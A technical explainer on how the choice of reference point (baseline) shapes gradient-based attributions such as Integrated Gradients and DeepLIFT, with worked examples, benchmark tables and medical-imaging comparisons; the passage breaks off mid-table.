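# Reference points and adversarial sample quality in gradient-based attribution

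## What is gradient-based attribution, and why does it need a reference point?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain individual predictions of a neural network. They give each input feature a score, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the network's output. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is the score of one class, such as "cow". The methods compute attributions from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Many of them also need a second input for comparison. This is the reference point, which most papers call the baseline.

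Attribution scores can help explain a classifier's mistakes. For example, the image classifier ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scored each pixel's contribution to the "cow" output and displayed the scores as a heatmap. The high scores lay on the one black sheep. Black sheep may have been scarce in the network's training photographs, and if so, a developer can address that. RISE computes its scores by hiding random parts of the picture and uses no gradients, but like gradient-based methods, it gives each pixel a score for one prediction.

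Neither the network nor the photograph determines the correct scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the problem as underdetermined, because each feature has an unknown score and there is only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many divisions fit. Every attribution method therefore adds its own conditions, and the choice of a reference point is among the most consequential.

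### The plain gradient and saturation

The simplest method uses no reference point. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Where the gradient is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest absolute value over the three colour channels if the image is in colour. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

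Saliency maps can help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a public localisation contest and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels, a restriction the winner did not have. But locating an object is not enough to explain a prediction. A network can label a picture "car" partly because of the road, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, and a map that correctly showed this would score worse in a localisation contest.

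The more serious trouble is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input that makes the failure easy to see:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. So f(x) equals x when x is below 1, and equals 1 when x is 1 or more. At x = 2 the curve is flat and the gradient is 0. A saliency map would therefore assign x no importance, even though x is the only feature and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input value, a common refinement, still gives 2 × 0 = 0.

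This is saturation, where the output no longer responds to changes in a feature that produced it. Smooth functions saturate too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1, the slope is only about 0.034, although the output has risen by about 0.993 since x = 0.

Removing features and watching the output, instead of taking gradients, can fail for the same reason. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a small network that has two inputs. Its output grows with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stops growing. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant when tested one at a time. Similarly, if a classifier needs to detect only one of two visible wheels to output "car" with full confidence,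 hiding either wheel alone has no effect.

### Integrated Gradients

The objection to the gradient already depended on a second input, because the rise of 1 in the output was measured from x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues make the point more generally by appealing to how people assign blame. They argue that calling something a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A reference point is an input that represents this absence. For object recognition, they use a black image.

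Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients along the whole way from the reference point to the input, so that it also picks up the stretch where the output was still rising. Write F for the network's output, x for the input and x′ for the reference point. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along a straight path from the reference point to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this path, and the factor in front is how much that feature changes from the reference point to the input.

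In the example above, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the points on the path are 2α. The slope of f is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In the two-input network, with both inputs at 1 and the reference point at (0, 0), the same calculation gives each input an attribution of 1/2.

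Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. In practice one evaluates the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so one-step IG with a reference point of zero is gradient times input, which again gives 0 for f at x = 2. Five steps give 0.8, and twenty-one give about 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output was strongly nonlinear.

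### What the axioms settle

There is no list of correct attributions to test against, so Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG based on properties that any reasonable method should have. Three of these properties recur throughout the literature.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the reference point.

*Sensitivity* has two parts. If the input and the reference point differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. If the output does not depend on a feature, that feature must receive zero attribution.

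*Implementation invariance* requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, however differently they compute it.

The plain gradient has the last property and lacks the other two, as f at x = 2 shows. IG has all three. Completeness follows in one step. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1:

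F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

Completeness implies the first part of sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, its attribution must equal the entire difference in output. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic: if the attributions add up to a total far from F(x) − F(x′), the sum used to compute them needs more steps.

The derivation doesn't require a straight path. Any smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, and only the division among the features changes. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. But a method that averages over many paths can satisfy the same requirements and disagree with IG. For example, suppose the function is the smaller of two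 numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both are 0 in the reference point. IG attributes the whole output to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, averages over every order in which the features could change and attributes 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

The derivation also doesn't restrict x′, so completeness holds whether the reference point is a black image, a grey one, or an unrelated photograph. In the toy example, moving the reference point from 0 to 1 changes the attribution of x from 1 to 0, and completeness still holds because f(2) − f(1) = 0. Wang and colleagues warn in general terms that the axioms may not suffice for a meaningful explanation. Completeness cannot help anyone choose a reference point, because it takes the reference point as given.

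### DeepLIFT and its reference input

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, avoids integration but still depends on a reference point. It runs a reference input through the network and records each neuron's activation as that neuron's reference value. Then it runs the actual input and takes the difference at each neuron. DeepLIFT divides the change in the output among the input features so that the shares add up to the whole change. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, and it is the same as completeness.

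DeepLIFT passes credit backwards by replacing each local gradient with a ratio of differences, called the multiplier. For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the basic version (the Rescale rule) divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. For f, with reference input 0 and actual input 2, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, although its gradient at the actual input is 0. The subtractions before and after the ReLU each contribute a factor of −1, so the overall multiplier is also 1/2. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1, the same as IG, from a single backward pass.

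The saving has a price, which is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues exhibit two networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with (0, 0) as the reference point, both output 1, and IG returns 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule also returns 1.5 and −0.5 for A, but 2 and −1 for B. Its results differ because it uses the activations recorded at the reference point, where the input to the outer ReLU is −1 in A and 0 in B. IG depends only on the function from input to output, so this difference cannot affect it.

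Shrikumar and colleagues note that even gradient times input has an implicit reference point, an input of all zeros. The plain gradient has none, which they consider a defect because the method then cannot show how the output behaves over a range of inputs. They advise choosing a reference point by asking what one wants to measure differences against. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the choice to the user.

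### Unfamiliar inputs and how papers score attributions

The network also has to process the reference point and every other point on the path. The straight line from a black image to a photograph of sheep passes through darkened copies of the photograph, the first of them almost entirely black. These copies are likely to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the network extrapolates on such a stretch and training does not constrain its gradients there, yet IG's integral counts those gradients like any others.

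The same difficulty affects the most common way of comparing attribution methods on images, the insertion and deletion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of their attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better because removing pixels that matter should reduce the probability quickly. Insertion adds the highest-scored pixels first to an empty or blurred image, and a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. This interpretation is loose, since a curve that declines slowly over the whole range can enclose the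 same area, but it gives a rough sense of scale.

"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with some other value, so the test has its own reference point. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, on the grounds that the output may fall simply because the altered image is unlike any the network was trained on. They turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated faults of the attribution method from faults of the network or of the altered images.

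### When the reference point is adversarial

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. If one gradually blends a photograph of a sheep into a photograph of a cow, the predicted class changes at some point, and the image at that point lies on the boundary.

The boundary is often very close to a clear photograph. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model assigns to a different class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks the same to a human but that the network labels differently. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest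 step in an 8-bit image. They found the direction of each shift from the sign of the gradient of the training loss with respect to that pixel. They explain that such small shifts are enough because their effects add up. In a linear model with 150,000 pixel values, steps of 0.007 that all push the output the same way move it by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference point where the network's output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself and not its difference from the output at the reference point. They add that a near-zero output is not enough, because an adversarial example can also produce one. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, then use it as the reference point for explaining a picture of an elephant. The attributions could then contain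 artefacts of the altered microscope. They therefore also want the reference point to contain no signal, so that whatever appears in the attributions comes from the input alone.

A later group of methods nevertheless finds its comparison input by adversarial search, starting from the image being explained. The resulting input is close to that image, but the network assigns it to another class. It is also full of signal, and whether it makes a fair comparison depends on the result of the search. The two questions are therefore what the reference point should be and what happens to the attributions when it comes from an adversarial search.

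## How much does the result change when the reference point changes?

The attributions can change completely, even for a function small enough to work out by hand. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 2), where the output is 2. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. IG therefore multiplies the change in each feature by the average value of the other feature along the path:

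IG₁ = (x₁ − x₁′) × (x₂ + x₂′)/2

IG₂ = (x₂ − x₂′) × (x₁ + x₁′)/2

Four reference points give four different answers:

| Reference point | Output there | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 3 | −1 |

On the path from (1, 0), x₁ stays at 1, so its attribution is 0 and x₂ receives all of the attribution. On the path from (0, 2), x₂ never changes, so x₁ receives all of it instead. On the path from (0, 4), x₂ decreases to reach the input, which lowers the output, so x₂'s attribution is negative.

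All four reference points have an output of 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and each pair of attributions adds up to 2, as completeness requires. More generally, any reference point of the form (0, t) has an output of 0 and gives the attributions 1 + t/2 and 1 − t/2, so varying t can produce any two numbers that add up to 2. A neutral output and the axioms are therefore not enough to determine a single answer.

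Attributions depend on the reference point even in a linear model, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show in *Carefully choose the baseline* using y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Relative to a reference point x′, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which equals wᵢxᵢ when x′ is all zeros. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the reference point matters only through the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In x₁·x₂, and in a deep network, the reference point also determines which gradients IG averages.

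### Features that equal their reference value

If a feature has the same value in the input and in the reference point, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero however large the gradients are. With a black reference image, for example, IG cannot mark a black pixel as important.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with the classifier Inception V4 on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The network correctly recognised a killer whale, but IG with a black reference did not highlight the black parts of the animal. Using another single colour as the reference hides the pixels of that colour instead. A black reference also lowers the scores of dark pixels that are not quite black. If two pixels have the same average gradient and one is a tenth as bright as the other, the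 darker one gets a tenth of the score. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports that IG with a zero reference mostly failed to highlight dark objects.

IG cannot distinguish a black pixel that means "nothing here" from one that shows something black, such as part of a killer whale. Giving the pixel no credit is defensible in the first case, because the reference value is supposed to represent absence, but the whale's black is present in the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which the confusion would be worse. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's blood sugar is 0. With an all-zero reference point, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, although such a level would be fatal.

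Removing the factor helps only in part. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proposes a variant of IG without it. At each step along the path, the method divides the change in output among the features in proportion to exp(g²/τ), where g is the feature's gradient at that step and τ is a constant the user sets. Applying this formula to x₁·x₂ with τ = 3, the paper's value for several networks, gives x₁ about 1.24, 1.05 and 1.54 for the reference points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). IG gives 1, 0 and 2. The spread is smaller, and x₁ no longer drops to zero when it equals its reference value, but the result still depends on the reference point. The exponential is also never zero, so even a feature that the function ignores gets a small share, which violates the second part of sensitivity.

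### The constant-shift experiment

In the x₁·x₂ example, the person changing the reference point knows they are changing it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that just encoding the data differently can change the reference point without anyone noticing.

They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. A first-layer neuron computes wᵀx + b, where w is its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Adding a shift m to every input adds wᵀm to this sum, so they subtracted wᵀm from the bias to cancel it. The rest of the network is unchanged. Both networks have the same gradients and make the same prediction for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

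An explanation of the two networks should arguably be identical too. Kindermans and colleagues call this requirement input invariance. The plain gradient met it and gradient times input did not. For IG, the result depended on the reference point:

- With a black image as the reference point, the attributions stayed the same. Kindermans and colleagues defined "black" as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the pictures, so the difference between input and reference point did not change.
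- With a vector of zeros as the reference point, the attributions changed. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the second network's digits were in effect compared with a white page.

With the black image as the reference point, IG's attributions stay the same only because this shift is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a faint checkerboard to all the pictures and adjusted the biases to match, the attributions changed with both reference points, and the checkerboard showed up in the heatmaps. They then made a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The heatmap for the digit showed a cat with both reference points, although the predictions had not changed.

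"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" concludes that methods whose attributions change when the inputs are shifted can be unreliable and open to deliberate manipulation. They can be, but the fault lies more in the rule for picking the reference point than in IG itself. If the reference point is shifted by the same amount as the inputs, then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, the gradients along the path match, and the attributions stay the same for all three shifts (uniform, checkerboard and cat). Rules such as "all zeros" or "the lowest value everywhere" fix the reference point's pixel values, and after a change of encoding the same values can represent a different picture.

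Developers routinely rescale their data, which can change what a reference point of zero represents. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a classic set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. In the original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state. After the usual normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each variable, the all-zero state is the average state. Leaving the reference point at zero therefore produces a different comparison in each case.

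### Changing the reference point on ImageNet

Toy functions and digit images show that attributions can change with the reference point, but not how much this matters for the networks people use. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several kinds of reference point on Inception V4, including blurred copies of the input, random noise and training photographs. The heatmaps differed visibly, and some seemed to outline the object better than others, which may tempt readers to prefer the reference points that produced them.

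Sturmfels and colleagues warn against judging attributions by how sensible they look. They altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner indicates the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner, which they confirmed by removing it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a heatmap that traced the digit and looked like a sensible explanation. Attributions that highlighted the corner looked wrong, even though they correctly identified what the network relied on.

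They also ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, replacing the highest-scored pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. Reference points drawn from uniform noise or from training photographs did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each heatmap. All the reference points performed about the same, only slightly better than a heatmap of random noise. They suspect this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

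They did not name a best reference point, and they had good reasons. They allowed 500 samples for every method, although randomly drawn reference points need more samples than a fixed one to give a stable result. They chose the strength of the blur and of the noise somewhat arbitrarily. Most seriously, the blurred reference did well in the blurring test, which suggests that a reference point may do well simply because it resembles what the test puts in place of the original pixels. They wondered whether a noise reference would benefit similarly from a test that replaced pixels with noise, but left this for later work.

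Goh and colleagues ran such a test in the same year, though for a different purpose. They deleted the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing them with random noise. Changing IG's reference point from zero to a single random noise image lowered the area under the curve from 23.63 to 21.51 on DenseNet121 and from 22.87 to 21.05 on ResNet152, improvements of 8 to 9%. The new attribution method they proposed reached 21.13 and 20.78 at its best fixed settings. Changing IG's reference point therefore achieved most of the new method's improvement over IG with a zero reference. But the test favored the noise reference because deleted regions were also replaced with noise, so these figures are not enough to establish that noise is better in general.

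More recent measurements show an even larger effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. It uses DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Guided IG is a variant of IG that chooses its path to avoid large gradients.

| Method | Zero reference | Average colour | Blurred input |
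|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

IG's score almost doubles when the reference changes from zero to blurred. Guided IG is far ahead of IG with the zero reference but slightly behind with the blurred one, so an experiment that used only one reference could favor either method, depending on which reference it used. The score of the paper's proposed method varied much less, by about 0.03.

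These scores still depend on how the test removes pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods under insertion and deletion is highly sensitive to this choice, as Sturmfels and colleagues suspected in 2020. The scores are good evidence that the reference point changes the attributions by a practically important amount, but weaker evidence about which reference point is best.

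### The reference point as a question

Mamalakis and colleagues accept all of this dependence and consider it useful. They see an attribution as the answer to a question of the form "why this output, as opposed to that one?", where the reference point determines "that one". Different reference points give different attributions because they define different questions.

Their example is a network that reads a map of surface temperatures for one year, taken from a climate simulation, and estimates the global temperature averaged over 80 such simulations. Averaging removes most of the natural variation between years, so the network has to separate the warming trend from passing events such as El Niño. For a simulated map of the year 2022 it predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this one prediction with four reference points:

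| Reference point | Prediction there | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

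The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second row and little in the first because the rows use different reference points. The second row shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century, while the first shows why the Earth is not at 0 °C, which has more to do with the heat stored in the tropics.

Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, and got almost the same four maps. The differences between the rows therefore come from the reference points rather than from something specific to IG. The researchers caution that their network was simple and the task close to linear, which makes methods more likely to agree. Higgs and colleagues have since found similar agreement between IG and Shapley values on the Lorenz system, which is far from linear but has only three inputs, as long as both methods used the average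 state as the reference point. Even with these limits, it seems safe to advise using the same reference point when comparing two attribution methods, because otherwise the comparison mixes differences between the methods with differences between the reference points.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) makes the same argument for Shapley values. One of its examples is a system for hiring furniture movers that accepts only men who are good at lifting. Its output is x₁·x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a man and x₂ is 1 for a good lifter. When the system accepts a man who lifts well, lifting gets all the credit if the reference point is a man who lifts badly, being male gets all of it if the reference point is a woman who lifts well, and each gets half if the reference point is a woman who lifts badly.

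Existing methods average over such comparisons but weight them differently, so their results disagree. In the example, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly, 10% are women who lift badly, and there are no women who lift well. KernelSHAP, which uses these proportions, assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. IME, which weights all four combinations equally, assigns 0.375 to each. Both calculations are correct, but someone checking the system for sex discrimination could conclude from the 0.05 that sex hardly matters, even though the system rejects every woman. A comparison with a woman who lifts well would reveal this, but the data contains no such applicant.

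### When the question does not determine the reference point

The reply works well when the user can put the reference point into words and wants that comparison. Suppose x₁ is a price and x₂ the number of items sold, so that x₁·x₂ is the revenue. Then (1, 0) means the same price with no sales, and (0, 2) means the same two items given away. As expected, the first comparison credits the sales and the second credits the price. Higgs and colleagues say that an explicit reference point "states the question being asked", which is true in this example.

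With a black reference image, IG explains why the network output "killer whale" for this photograph and not for a black rectangle. Most users instead want to know what the network would have done without the information in certain pixels, but a black pixel is also information. Similarly, a blood sugar level of 0 describes a dying patient rather than a missing measurement.

Even a carefully worded question can fit many reference points. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) ask what pushes the network towards a class, compared with being undecided. For a classifier with two classes, "undecided" means an output of 0.5, so the reference point must lie on the decision boundary. They trained a small network on artificial data with two features and explained one input using two points on the network's boundary. Both attributions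 were positive with the nearer point, but one was negative with the more distant point. They say this happened because the path from the distant point crosses the boundary again on its way to the input and collects gradients from an unrelated part of the boundary.

When a new reference point flips the sign of an attribution, more than the emphasis has changed. Morasso and colleagues mention a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region. A doctor would read the sign as showing whether a larger volume counts towards health or towards disease. If the sign flips between two reference points at which the classifier is equally undecided, the doctor would draw opposite conclusions from them. Their experiments used only artificial data, so it is unclear how often this happens in medical practice, but switching from (0, 0)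 to (0, 4) already flips the sign of x₂'s attribution in the product x₁·x₂.

IG's DiffID score on ResNet18 is 0.156 with a black reference image and 0.272 with an image of one average colour, although neither image contains information about any object. These results do not support the suggestion by Mamalakis and colleagues that a single reference point without information should be enough for a classifier because the classes already supply the alternatives. Most users of an image classifier probably want a comparison with "no information", but that does not determine what colour the missing pixels should be.

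## Which single reference point should stand for missing information?

Researchers have proposed four criteria for choosing a reference point:

- *Neutral output.* The network finds no evidence for the explained class in it.
- *No visible signal.* A person looking at it sees nothing of interest.
- *Closeness to the training data.* The network has learned from inputs like it.
- *Closeness to the explained input.* It differs from that input as little as possible.

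Sundararajan and colleagues ask for the first two. Morasso and colleagues keep the first and replace the second with the last two. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, do the same for medical images. They require that the network's output for the disease, C(x′), is approximately 0, that x′ belongs to the set of plausible scans, and that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small. They call this semantic missingness. A reference point that satisfies it is a plausible scan of the same patient without the disease.

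These criteria conflict. Training photographs all show something, so an image without any signal is unlike all of them. A reference close to the explained input can't be empty either, because an image close to a photograph of sheep still shows the sheep. If the only requirements are a neutral output and closeness to the input, an adversarial example meets both. Requiring closeness to the training data is supposed to exclude such examples, but there is no exact test for whether an image is plausible.

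Even "neutral" has two meanings. Morasso and colleagues mean an undecided output of 0.5. Geiger and colleagues also speak of a neutral output, but one of their methods for generating reference points searches until the network is 99% confident that the scan is healthy. With the first meaning, IG explains why the network output "diseased" rather than an undecided score. With the second, IG explains why the output was "diseased" rather than "healthy", and divides about twice as much probability among the pixels.

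### What the simple candidates assume

Geiger and colleagues compared several reference points on three kinds of medical image: pressure maps of the oesophagus during swallowing, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, and brain scans with tumours. Doctors had outlined the diseased region in 80, 263 and 277 test images, respectively. The table gives the share of IG's total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

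| Reference point | Pressure maps | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average of all healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

No row in the table has the best score in every column. As in the localisation contest, a good score for marking the right region doesn't show that the network relied on that region.

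A constant colour is a good reference point if that colour never carries information, but black often does in skin photographs. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion. They rejected a black reference because black is strongly associated with melanoma, so IG would assign almost no attribution to the pixels that most suggest cancer.

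The table partly supports this reasoning. Tumours in the brain scans are mostly bright, and black does much better than white on those scans. A collapsed lung can show up as a dark area, and there white does slightly better. The pressure maps do not fit, because black does better than white even though several of their disease classes consist of absent or reduced pressure. Low pixel values encode that pressure, so a black reference should hide the disease. The colour of the disease therefore cannot be the only thing that matters.

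**Noise** can stand for missing information if a random pattern means nothing to the network. Margeloiu and colleagues either drew every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1 or added normally distributed noise ε to the explained image. In the second case, x′ = x + ε, so the factor x − x′ in IG's formula is −ε, and each attribution is the average gradient multiplied by a random number. They displayed absolute values, which hides the random signs but not the random sizes, and judged the maps by eye.

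*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows ImageNet examples in which a noise reference gives neighbouring pixels of the same object very different scores. Uniform noise was among the better choices in Sturmfels and colleagues' deletion tests on ImageNet, but it came last on the pressure maps and tied for last on the chest X-rays.

**A blurred copy** keeps the coarse layout of brightness and colour, so using it assumes that the network's evidence lies in the fine detail. If the explained photograph is itself blurred, the copy is nearly identical to it and most attributions shrink towards zero. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with artificially blurred ImageNet pictures. They also point out that some networks are trained on blurred pictures to make them more robust, and can then be as confident about the copy as about the original. In that case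 the output at the reference point is far from neutral, and IG's attributions sum to almost zero because completeness requires them to sum to the difference between the two outputs.

**The average of the data** assumes the average is a typical case. The average healthy image was the best reference in the table on the pressure maps but among the worst on the brain scans. Heads differ in shape and position, so the average head probably differs from the patient's in many places that have nothing to do with a tumour, and IG can give credit to all of those places. Morasso and colleagues mention a benchmark by Arras and colleagues in which average images did better than an all-zero reference, so the result depends on how well the images line up.

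In a dynamical system, the average state may be one that never occurs. The Lorenz-63 system, which Higgs and colleagues used to test attribution methods, shows this clearly:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The chaotic system's states trace a butterfly shape with two wings. Changing the signs of x and y turns one wing into the other, so over a long run x and y both average 0, and the average state lies between the wings. But when x and y are both 0, their rates of change are also 0. A system in that state would stay at x = y = 0 forever while z shrank towards 0, never swinging from wing to wing. The chaotic system therefore never passes through its average state. The question "Why this forecast, and not the forecast for the average state?" is clear, but answering it requires a comparison with a state that cannot arise and that the network was not trained on.

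**The farthest input** sets every pixel to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from its value in the explained image, so it differs from that image more than any other candidate does. Every pixel changes by at least half the full range, so no colour is hidden. Sturmfels and colleagues included this candidate in their comparison. Using it means treating the opposite of a value as its absence. For a white bird on a dark background, it is a black bird on a white background, which still shows the outline of the object that is supposed to be missing. It also treats almost identical pixels differently, since 0.49 becomes 1 and 0.51 becomes 0.

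### The nearest undecided input

In their 2025 guidelines, Morasso and colleagues recommend computing a separate reference point for each input. The reference should be the closest point to the input that lies both on the decision boundary and inside the region that the training data cover. Choosing the closest point prevents the straight path between the two from crossing the boundary more than once, because any earlier crossing would be closer to the input.

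Their search algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, finds points on the boundary of a two-class network as follows:

1. Start from some input and compute the network's output p for it.
2. Pick a random training example of the class that is currently losing.
3. Move towards that example by the fraction |p − 0.5| of the distance, multiplied by a factor that can shrink with every step.
4. Repeat until p is close enough to 0.5.

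The user runs this search many times and keeps the boundary point closest to the explained input. Morasso and colleagues prove that the steps never become zero away from the boundary. This does not prove that the search reaches the boundary, because the steps could shrink so fast that they add up to less than the remaining distance.

The tests of the search used four artificial datasets: 2,000 points with two features, a spiral, a set with three features, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of the 5,290 pixels carried information. The networks classified between 97.9% and 99.5% of the examples correctly. With two features, the boundary points coincided with the boundary computed by SplineCAM, which is exact in two dimensions. These are good results for finding a boundary, but the evidence for the attributions consists of example plots in which the nearest boundary point gave only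 positive attributions.

Positive attributions are weak evidence of accuracy because the choice of reference can force them. For example, suppose a network's score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ and the network is undecided when s = 0. The table compares two undecided reference points, the one nearest the input and (0, 0), for two inputs that both score 5.

| Input | Reference point | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
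|---|---|---|---|
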